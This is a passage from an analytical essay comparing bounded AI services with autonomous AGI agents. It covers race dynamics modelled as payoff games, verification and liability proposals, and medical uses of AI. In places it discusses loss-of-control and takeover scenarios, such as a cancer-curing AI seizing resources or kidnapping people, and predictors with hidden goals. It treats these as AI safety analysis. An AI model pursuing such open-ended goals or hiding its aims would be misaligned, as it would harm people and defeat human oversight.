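Shah guessed that Drexler would reject the premise, because an AGI would not be much more capable than the services around it. Dai replied that Drexler would then not have needed to discuss defences against AGI in particular, since ordinary policing of people armed with AI services would be enough. Dai's best guess was that Drexler expected a delay because AGI agents required conceptual breakthroughs. Drexler was less confident of this by 2023, so Dai's objection is stronger now than in 2019.

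Rivalry between great powers also makes it harder to prepare. If the United States built Drexler's surveillance system, it would have to monitor Chinese laboratories, and China would probably see this as an attempt at domination. Drexler knows that defensive preparations can look threatening. He hopes for impartial security services but doesn't say how rival governments would agree on them.

Still, Dai's objection doesn't show that the winner would need an open-ended agent. Drexler grants in section 31 that whoever leads in applying AI to AI research could pull far ahead and gain a decisive advantage. But automated research is a service, so a government that had it could ask for better missiles, then better factories, then better codebreaking, and come to dominate its rivals through a series of bounded jobs. The race therefore gives a government reason to want overwhelming capability soon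 and to skip checks that cause delay, but not to want a system whose goal never ends. A government in a hurry might still build one by mistake.

### Would the first AGI bring dominance?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known case for a decisive advantage in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks, will give an advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, *The Manhattan Trap*, 2024). Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND were more cautious in a 2025 paper on five national security problems. The first is that AGI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack so complete that the enemy couldn't retaliate in kind.

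Katzke and Futerman point out that a leap in military power gives a country a decisive advantage only if it meets two conditions. It must be sudden, because rivals could otherwise keep up or intervene before it was complete. It must also defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country is not at its enemy's mercy while it can still destroy that enemy's cities.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI could meet the second condition. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of five essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. An attacker would have to disarm a nuclear power on the first attempt, without having tested the plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect them from networks and find other ways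 to deliver them. Fearon concludes that even a country with huge economic and conventional advantages from AGI couldn't safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

This is a good argument against sudden conquest. It is weaker against slow dominance, in which one country's economy grows so much faster that others have to accept its terms. But a country would gain that kind of lead by spreading AI through its factories, laboratories and offices, and Drexler's services would do this just as well as an AGI agent would. Katzke and Futerman also note that several superhuman narrow systems might bring economic benefits similar to those of AGI.

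However, governments may act on a mistaken belief. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, argues that stability depends on what leaders expect from the technology, regardless of what it can actually do. A government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to escape nuclear deterrence could race, or even attack, over an advantage that doesn't exist.

### Two races with China

In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon official Mark Beall argues that people confuse two races. He describes the first as competition with China for economic and military supremacy, and the second as the race to AGI or superintelligence, which he considers a contest between humanity and its own creations. He wants the United States to "dominate the first without triggering disaster in the second".

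For the first race, he recommends tighter export controls, more power stations and faster adoption of AI by the armed forces. For the second, he wants a treaty with China, because he thinks nobody can yet build advanced AI that people can reliably steer.

Beall's distinction supports Drexler, because if a country can win the useful race with services, it doesn't have to enter the dangerous one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that a race needs a finish line and that economic competition has none, since no level of GDP ends it. If reaching AGI first gave no decisive advantage, coming second would be much less frightening.

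The two races share most of their inputs. A company that buys more chips to sell better coding agents can use the same chips to train a more general and autonomous successor. A rival can find the data centres in satellite images but can't tell from the images which race they are for. Beall's policy therefore needs some way to separate the two races.

### A game with two versions

A simple game shows how much depends on whether people can control AGI. Suppose the United States and China each choose to show restraint or to race. The invented numbers below are the value of each outcome to one country, and the game is the same for the other.

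| This country's choice | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 1 |
| Race, if the winner can control AGI | 4 | 2 |
| Race, if nobody can control AGI | 2 | 2 |

If the winner can control AGI, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the rival races. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a model that *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) applies to the AGI race.

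If nobody can control AGI, racing has a payoff of 2 whether the rival races or restrains itself. If the rival restrains itself with probability *p*, the expected payoff from restraint is 3*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, so restraint is better when *p* is above one half. Each country now wants to do whatever the other does, so it is stable for both to race or for both to restrain themselves. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and argue that it is the better model of a race to superintelligence.

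The paper bases this conclusion on the racers' own assumptions. If superintelligence could defeat any army, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it. Rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their fellow citizens. In the paper's example, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Cooperating is then the better choice if the chance that the rival will cooperate is greater than one in nine, so each side needs only modest trust in the other.

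But the danger of AGI doesn't always make restraint rational, because a catastrophe would also hit the country that held back. To see this, take the first version of the game and subtract an expected loss *L* from both countries whenever at least one of them races:

- If the rival restrains, racing pays 4 − *L* and restraint pays 3.
- If the rival races, racing pays 2 − *L* and restraint pays 1 − *L*.

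When the rival races, the expected loss is the same either way, so racing is still better by 1. Restraint is the better choice only if *p* is greater than 1 ÷ *L*. The threshold is again one half with an expected loss of 2 and one fifth with a loss of 5. With a loss of 1 or less, restraint is not better at any value of *p*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a more elaborate model. Waiting does not protect the second country to build AGI if it faces the same ruin whatever it does.

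Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it. The United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, so it races to avoid the larger risk. If inspections persuaded it that the chance of a Chinese project was only 5 per cent, it would hold back.

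### What makes a race more dangerous?

The games above treat restraint as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses its own safety level. Teams differ in skill, and safety precautions slow them down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety level wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.6 has a 60 per cent chance of success and a 40 per cent chance of disaster.

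The paper's formula gives a 50 per cent risk of disaster with two teams and 80 per cent with five if skill varies over the same range as care, nobody knows how skilled any team is, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If the teams consider a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, the risk falls to zero with two teams and 60 per cent with five, because less hostile rivals have less reason to cut corners to beat each other.

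Information about rivals can make the race more dangerous. If two hostile teams know each other's skill, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a close rival has to take more risks to stay ahead. Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 collection that a faster, more transparent race might be safer, since uncertainty about rivals leads to miscalculation. Both views could be right, because Kreps is concerned with war and Armstrong and colleagues with accidents. Inspectors could check that a country isn't racing without adding to the accident risk if they learned nothing about how good its researchers were.

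*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. In its model, a country either pauses completely or races, with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. The model expresses the harm from losing control as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. The thresholds below follow from the paper's formulas, assuming two equally capable countries, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.

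| Cost of losing control, as a multiple of the benefit of winning | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust |
| Above about 8.9 | Both pause |

A smaller prize makes it easier to pause. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the benefit, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When the countries are unequal, the leader may prefer to pause because it will probably win anyway, while the country behind may race because it sees a chance to overtake.

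Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would move the world down the table. Their evidence includes the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from advanced AI, and Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety that year. But Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The beliefs of the few people who could order a race or a pause matter most, and those can change with an election.

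### What the two governments are pursuing

American policy is openly competitive, but its goal is vague. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the US acquire AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project. Trump has since made the same comparison for the Genesis Mission, which he launched in November 2025 to use AI for scientific discovery. The AI services Drexler describes would suit that work.

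On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force will coordinate federal efforts to keep America in the lead, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* quotes Clayton: "The risk of not being first is high."

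The name isn't necessarily a commitment to Beall's second race, although it sounds like one. Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New 'Super Intelligence Force' On AI* explains that Trump had ordered federal agencies five days earlier to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". A promise to lead the world in super intelligence could therefore mean selling more chips and chatbots, or being first to build a machine that outperforms all of humanity. Using one term for both will make it harder for U.S. officials to win the first race without starting the second, and for Chinese officials to know which race they are in.

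China's government has emphasised using AI more than reaching AGI first. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, but warn that an American rush could provoke it to start.

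Chinese companies are less restrained. The AI company DeepSeek says it wants to build AGI, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. An American official could reasonably suspect that the Chinese government would take control of such a project if it succeeded.

Axios reported in September 2026 that the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, and the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents. These steps could help in the trust dilemma, where each side needs some confidence in the other. They would do little in the prisoner's dilemma, where a country gains by racing even if it trusts its rival not to. Neither government has agreed to limit AGI development.

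### Racing between companies

Companies also fear coming second. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the 2025 collection that commercial rivalry already leads AI developers to cut corners on safety. A company that pauses alone is like the country that gets 1 for restraining alone, because it may lose customers, investors and researchers to a competitor that continues.

Anthropic shows how strong this pressure can be. Its leaders have warned about the dangers of AI more often than most, but in February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics have since signed a public statement calling it "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, they accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

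The statement reflects what critics think about Anthropic and isn't independent evidence of the company's motives. Even if the accusation is right, the race it describes is for AI that improves AI. Drexler expected services to do that work, so a company could win this race with bounded research systems. The danger is that the company might be tempted to let one of these systems choose its own research goals if that saved time.

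A government can end a race between companies in its own country by imposing the same rules on all of them, but rival countries have no government above them to do this. So far the Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures. Outlook India reports that leading AI companies agreed at the White House to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions of safety standards. An accord with credible audits might be enough if the companies would all rather be careful and are held back only by distrust of one another. It will need penalties if each company gains by cheating.

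### Would verified limits change the payoffs?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, proposes legal limits on AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants hard caps on the computing power that developers can use to train and run AI. He would also hold AGI developers strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm their systems caused even if they had been careful. Developers of more limited systems would be protected from this liability.

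Liability would change a company's payoffs, but only up to what the company is worth. Suppose a company expects to gain $20 billion by releasing a risky system first, and the system has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $50 billion, so a company that had to pay for all of it would not release the system. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is $10 billion and the release is still profitable. This is a good reason to have caps as well as liability for the worst risks. Neither American liability law nor an American cap would restrain a Chinese government project.

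An international cap could change the prisoner's dilemma if both sides could verify it. Suppose a country that secretly races gets a payoff of 4 if its rival doesn't notice, but only 2 if the rival notices in time and starts racing too. If the probability of timely detection is *v*, the average payoff from cheating is 4 − 2*v*. Mutual restraint gives each side 3, so cheating is worse than restraint when *v* exceeds one half. Inspections could miss many violations and still work, but only if they found the others early enough for the rival to catch up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* warns that verification could slow most of the race and still leave it unstable near the end, when one side might make a final dash.

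Aguirre thinks governments can enforce caps through the few companies that make advanced AI chips. Katzke and Futerman are also optimistic, because they expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres and to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. They concede that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would make such a project harder to detect.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic in the 2025 collection. Arms control works best when inspectors can tell military from civilian equipment without learning other secrets. They argue that AI fails this test because its military and civilian uses are closely integrated and often identical. General-purpose models support their view, since the same training run can produce both a commercial product and a step towards superintelligence. A cap on total computing power avoids the need to judge what a system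 is for, but it restricts harmless uses that need a lot of computing.

Governments could also reduce the harm of coming second. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the United States more resilient to a rival's advanced AI, whether or not the rival builds it first. In the game, this would raise the payoff for restraining alone. If that payoff rose from 1 to 2.5, a country would no longer have to race just because its rival did. But a country that could control AGI would still gain by racing alone, since its payoff would be 4 instead of the 3 it would get if both restrained.

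Sharing the prize would address both problems. If a country that won alone had to give 1.5 of its 4 points to its rival, both would end up with 2.5. Restraint would then be better whatever the rival did, earning 3 points instead of 2.5 if the rival also held back, and 2.5 instead of 2 if the rival raced. But sharing would be hard to enforce, because a country with a decisive advantage could refuse to share. The promise is most credible if the first AGI brings wealth without dominance, but then countries also have less reason to race.

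A country would also lose more under Aguirre's limits than under a ban on Drexler's AGI agents. Aguirre's definition doesn't include open-ended goals, so an expert agent with broad knowledge that works alone for days could fall under the strictest rules even if it stops when its task is done. Companies already sell early versions of such agents, and a country that restricted them would give up some useful services along with the dangerous systems. Aguirre considers this a small sacrifice because he expects AI tools to provide most of the benefits people want.

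## Does human welfare depend on AGI agents?

Giving up AGI agents would be a small sacrifice only if narrow AI services could do nearly as much for human welfare. Medicine is a good test case because almost everyone wants better treatments and people die waiting for them.

### Curing cancer as many jobs

Drexler discusses the problem in section 28 of his report, starting with Soares's example of a superintelligent system told to cure cancer without harming the patient. That instruction doesn't rule out stealing resources, covering the planet with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people for experiments.

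Drexler replies that nobody has to give one system the whole task. Medical research already consists of very different jobs, and many of the people involved check one another's work. The first two columns of the table follow his list, and the last gives an invented example of a bounded job for an AI service.

| Area | Activities and participants | A bounded job for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | Developing techniques, running experiments, modelling biological systems | Predict which of 500 compounds will bind to a tumour protein |
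| Research direction | Funding, project management, competitors, reviewers | Compare ten grant proposals by cost and likely benefit |
| Clinical practice | Patients, physicians, health services | Explain the odds of two treatments to a patient |
| Oversight | Citizens' groups, regulators, legislatures | Find the parts of a trial plan that people would object to |

No system in the table has the goal of curing cancer. Kidnapping patients would not help the one that predicts binding, which finishes when it returns its list. Drexler adds that laws and institutional rules typically require human oversight of research spending, experiments on living subjects and treatment. Oversight is therefore "part of the task", and an AI that skipped a patient's consent would have failed at that task. He also expects AI to help the overseers, for example by describing how a complex research plan would affect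 people.

One of his supporting arguments is now weaker. He found it difficult to imagine developers treating all of medical research as a single task for one generic system to learn, but today's general-purpose models can read papers, analyse data and draft trial plans. Even if one model does all of this work, it can still do it as separate jobs with separate overseers.

A greater worry is that nobody will take responsibility for the whole project, as happened with the teams of AI programmers in the sepsis experiment. Ethics committees and regulators guard against this in a single clinical trial. A research programme of thousands of AI jobs would need someone with similar authority over all of it.

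### The virtual biologist

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei hopes for a "virtual biologist" that does nearly everything biologists do. It would design experiments, invent new methods, and either run experiments through laboratory robots or tell people which ones to run, as a professor directs graduate students. He thinks people are wrong to picture AI in biology as just a better way to analyse data.

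Amodei estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering living things. A tiny number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many discoveries also come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He guesses that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent, and so fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

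If he is right, Karnofsky's tools would miss much of the benefit, because they would leave people to run the research. Drexler's services would not necessarily miss it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei again defines the AI he expects as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and able to work alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification as an employee would. This requires great breadth and freedom to act, but a foundation could still order a new method for delivering genes to brain cells, with a set budget and deadline.

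The hardest part of a professor's job to turn into an AI service is deciding which problems are worth working on for the next ten years. Human scientists rely on grants that expire, so someone outside the laboratory regularly decides whether the work should continue. AI systems that do research could be governed the same way, provided that the people who renew the grants understand the work they are funding.

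### Thinking, experiments or institutions?

Amodei's forecast depends on good ideas being the main thing that medicine lacks. If the bottleneck is experiments or institutions instead, a million virtual biologists would spend most of their time waiting for cells to grow or for trials and approvals to finish.

He expects progress to be about ten times as fast, rather than a hundred, because animal experiments can take months and human ones years. But he thinks most major discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. He blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work.

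Statistics support him on this, because larger effects can be detected in smaller trials. Suppose 20 per cent of patients recover without a new drug. If the drug raises this to 25 per cent, a trial needs about 1,100 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the drug raises it to 60 per cent, about 20 in each group are enough. Safety testing is harder to speed up. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, a trial has to treat about 3,000 people, however skilled the drug's designer was.

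One reader in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objected that Amodei's essay doesn't explain why AI would stay only a little smarter than the best humans for 5 to 10 years. Amodei had suggested in a footnote that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns. This supports Drexler's case for AI services, because an AGI agent would then add little for laboratories that already had plenty of excellent services.

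### What AI has done for medicine so far

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes scientific AI as ranging from dedicated models trained on scientific data to agents that generate hypotheses and laboratories run by AI. The best-known dedicated model is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements, and by 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug-like molecules, and a related system, AlphaProteo, designs new proteins that bind to a chosen target.

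AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can transform a field without being an agent. Aguirre notes that it used about one hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. But its problem was unusually well defined, and it learned from about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Nobody has a comparable dataset on treatments that slow ageing. General-purpose models have since also begun to do some protein design.

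AI-designed drugs give better evidence about the bottleneck, because they have to go through human trials. In about 18 months, Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein to attack in a fatal lung disease and to design a drug, rentosertib, against it. Human testing began in late 2021, and the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients came out in June 2025. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but the trial was small, and testing had already taken more than twice as long as the design.

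Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group counted trial results up to the end of 2023 for drugs discovered with AI. In phase 1 trials, which mainly test safety, 21 of 24 succeeded, well above the industry's usual rate. In phase 2 trials, which test whether a drug works, 4 of 10 succeeded, which is about normal. The samples are small, but the results suggest that AI had become better at designing molecules than at working out what causes a disease. Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that its developers found with computer models of molecular physics and machine learning, succeeded in two phase 3 trials in late 2025.

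If drugs pass the three phases of clinical trials 50, 40 and 60 per cent of the time, 12 in 100 get through. Raising the phase 1 rate to 85 per cent brings this to about 20. Also doubling the phase 2 rate, to 80 per cent, brings it to about 41. Better thinking about disease could therefore greatly increase the number of new drugs even if trials stayed as slow as they are, which supports Amodei's argument. But finding the cause of a particular disease is a bounded task, so a narrow AI service could do it.

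### A diagnostic panel and a search for enzymes

Microsoft's MAI-DxO puts a general-purpose model in a bounded role. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 and coordinates several agents that challenge one another's conclusions, like a panel of doctors. It asks questions and orders tests before settling on a diagnosis. In October 2026 Microsoft published a comparison with generalist physicians in the journal *Science*, which *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) summarises:

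| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians with reference materials |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from a medical journal | 83% | 36% |
| 325 emergency patients admitted to hospital | 80% | 47% |

On the very hard cases, physicians without reference materials got 22 per cent right. In *AI vs doctors*, Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) had criticised an earlier version of the test for denying physicians textbooks and colleagues' help, so the new comparison addresses part of their criticism. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO's tests cost an estimated third to half as much as the physicians'.

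These tests all used written cases. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), software sometimes generated an answer when a patient's record did not contain one. Clinicians who reviewed 71 of the emergency cases corrected 13 of the diagnoses in the answer key. These flaws probably don't explain the gaps of 33 and 47 percentage points. However, a correct diagnosis helps a patient only if the right treatment follows. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a Boston hospital.

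An agent search from September 2026 comes closer to Amodei's virtual biologist. Anthropic said about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

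The dispute matters because, if people pointed the agents in a promising direction, the search shows how fast agents can pursue a good question but not that they can choose one. Either way, the search was a bounded job, and in early October nobody knew what the enzymes do, which takes laboratory work to find out.

### The price of waiting

If AGI agents would bring cures sooner than narrow AI services, people would die waiting for the services to find them. About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient may die in the operation, but will eventually die of the disease without it.

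In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live. Superintelligence could provide medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it would kill everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

The launch is therefore worthwhile for any risk below about 97 per cent. If the new medicine added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 per cent.

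This model compares having superintelligence with never having it. Bostrom does not distinguish AGI agents from services, and Drexler expects services to reach superintelligent levels too. A test of Drexler's claim would compare launching AGI agents now with waiting some years for services that provide the same medicine. If people have an average of 40 years left and a constant risk of death, 2.5 per cent of them die each year. On those figures, waiting ten years for safe services is better than launching an AGI agent now if the agent's risk of killing everyone is above about 21 per cent.

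But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year. At that rate, the ten-year wait is better if the agent's risk exceeds about 7 per cent, and a one-year wait if it exceeds about 0.7 per cent. If the services also carried some risk, these thresholds would apply roughly to the difference between the two risks. The welfare case for AGI agents therefore depends on how much slower services would be, and Bostrom's paper does not address this question.

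Bostrom also argues that if specialised AI services produced an effective treatment for ageing, waiting for safety research could do less harm and the best launch date could be considerably later. He thinks such a treatment is unlikely to arrive quickly, partly because it would need clinical trials.

Bostrom's calculation counts only the interests of people alive today. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay to avoid extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper argues for accelerating AI, which Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself imply particular policies, and many versions of his model recommend a short pause between building AGI and fully deploying it.

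### Better tools for human scientists

Aguirre accepts that curing all diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". He would still rather give powerful tools to existing biologists and chemists. Under his proposal, a tool may be highly capable, highly broad or highly autonomous, but not all three. Developers could also combine several tools into a larger system that people can follow and control, an idea he credits to Drexler and others.

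For tools that act on their own, he wants the kind of guarantee engineers give in other safety-critical fields, with a figure for the chance of failure and a good reason to believe it. Ideally, the reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the system down.

Aguirre argues that if AGI has some unique benefit, people can wait until it is safe and "almost everyone" will still enjoy it. At today's death rate, though, about 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait. His argument therefore holds only if AGI is dangerous enough to justify that loss, and he believes it is.

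He acknowledges in a footnote that improving one of the three properties tends to improve the others, so it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. One of his remedies is to train models that are poor at planning, which would make them safer but much less useful for designing a long series of experiments.

### A scientist that does not act

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would explain data and estimate how likely a statement is to be true. It would have no goals of its own and keep no memory from one question to the next.

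It could still guide research by forming competing theories from the available data and suggesting experiments that best distinguish between them. People would run these experiments and add the results to the data.

Suppose two theories about a tumour are equally likely. One gives a drug a 90 per cent chance of shrinking the tumour, and the other gives it 10 per cent. Trying the drug would provide, on average, 0.53 of the one bit of information needed to be certain which theory is right. If the theories gave chances of 60 and 40 per cent, the same experiment would provide only 0.03 bits. A system can rank experiments by this measure without preferring either result.

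Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue formally that such a system is unlikely to develop hidden goals. Its training would treat most human writing as evidence that somebody made a claim, and would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. The probability of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most the product of two numbers:

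- the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some over others
- the most that training could multiply this share

For instance, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training multiplied that share by 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to think both numbers are small but have not measured them. They also leave the method for preparing the training text to future work.

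*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, objects, among other things, that the best answer to how to cure cancer might include building an agent to do it. Armstrong made a similar argument about tools. A second copy of the predictor could check answers and withhold those that seem too dangerous, but Bengio's 2025 paper concedes that asking for plans could bring back some of the risks of agents.

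The post also claims that an AI can't learn what causes what without acting. This is less convincing, because people would run experiments for it and give it the results.

Its most practical objection is that a system that can't explore by itself will fall behind rivals that can. The size of the gap depends on the research. If a cell culture takes three weeks, an extra day for a person to set up the next experiment hardly matters. But if agents take 21 hours to search DNA databases, waiting for a person after every step could remove most of their speed advantage.

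LawZero, the non-profit where Bengio leads this work, seems to expect demand for more agency. Its paper *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists medicine among the expected uses and says LawZero's researchers are now working on agentic extensions. The formal safety argument does not cover these extensions.

### Superintelligence for one field

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft AI, proposed "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He wants AI that far outperforms people on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and works within set limits. He contrasts this with an unbounded, highly autonomous system.

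MAI-DxO fits this description as a product, but it depends on GPT-5, which is not specific to medicine. Microsoft may reduce this dependence. Microsoft AI's *Our values in operation* describes plans to build an advanced healthcare model with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The new model would have to keep up with general-purpose models, which have overtaken specialised medical models before.

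Restricting a system to medicine does not make it safe either, because knowledge that helps scientists design a vaccine can also help someone design a virus. Aguirre would probably put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and took no actions of its own.

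## Would curiosity and ambition produce AGI agents anyway?

People might build AGI agents even if nobody needs them. In section 12.10 of his report, Drexler concedes that AGI will probably be built "unless actively prevented", because so many people long to create it. Comprehensive AI services would make this easier, since they could also develop AGI agents.

Weak practical incentives mean that a ban on AGI agents would give up little of practical value, but someone would still have to pass the ban and enforce it against people who want to build an AGI agent for other reasons, such as curiosity or ambition.

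Something similar happened in genetics in 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos to make them resistant to HIV. Their father had the virus, but clinics could already stop fathers from passing it on by washing the sperm. A Chinese court found that the scientist had acted for fame and profit, and sentenced him to three years in prison. Governments could easily forbid the practice because almost no patients needed it, but one ambitious person with a small laboratory had already done it.

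### Four motives

Curiosity, prestige, ideology and profit can all lead people to pursue AGI, but they don't all lead to the same machine.

| Motive | What the person wants | Would bounded services be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | To learn how intelligence works and whether a machine can have it | Often, but not for someone who wants to study an independent agent |
| Prestige | Admiration for a great achievement | Yes, if other people admire services as much |
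| Ideology | A different future, perhaps with artificial successors to humanity | Not for someone who wants free artificial minds |
| Profit | Money | Yes, if services earn as much |

Researchers have been curious about general machine intelligence since the field began. In 1955, John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed the summer workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, to explore the conjecture that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Baum (2017), in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, notes that people have long considered AGI the "grand dream" or "holy grail" of the field. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that researchers should choose more specific goals instead, which suggests that AGI has kept its appeal.

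Chan and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2015 that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", even though he expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. This is good evidence that curiosity can outweigh a scientist's misgivings. But Hinton was explaining why he did AI research at all, and researchers can satisfy much of that curiosity by working on a chess engine or a language model.

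Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, comes closer to wanting an AGI agent for its own sake. In 2022 he called the creation of "beings of far greater intelligence than current humans" a "great and glorious goal". AI services can't substitute for that, because he wants the beings themselves.

Chan and colleagues find that prestige gives researchers, companies and countries a reason to build impressive agents. Researchers get publications, grants and promotions, companies attract the best scientists, and countries can show what they are capable of. Prestige may be easier to redirect than curiosity because it depends on what other people admire. Most geneticists condemned the gene-editing experiment, for example, so anyone who repeated it could expect less prestige.

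### What builders say they want

OpenAI, which popularized the term AGI, defines it in a way that AI services could satisfy. In its 2018 charter, the company describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't require open-ended goals or self-modification, so a system that completed one assigned job after another could qualify. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also leaves out autonomy and only requires systems to be "generally smarter than humans".

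Aguirre mentions a third definition of AGI. Leaked documents about OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that brings in $100 billion for OpenAI. A large enough collection of translation and coding services could meet that definition.

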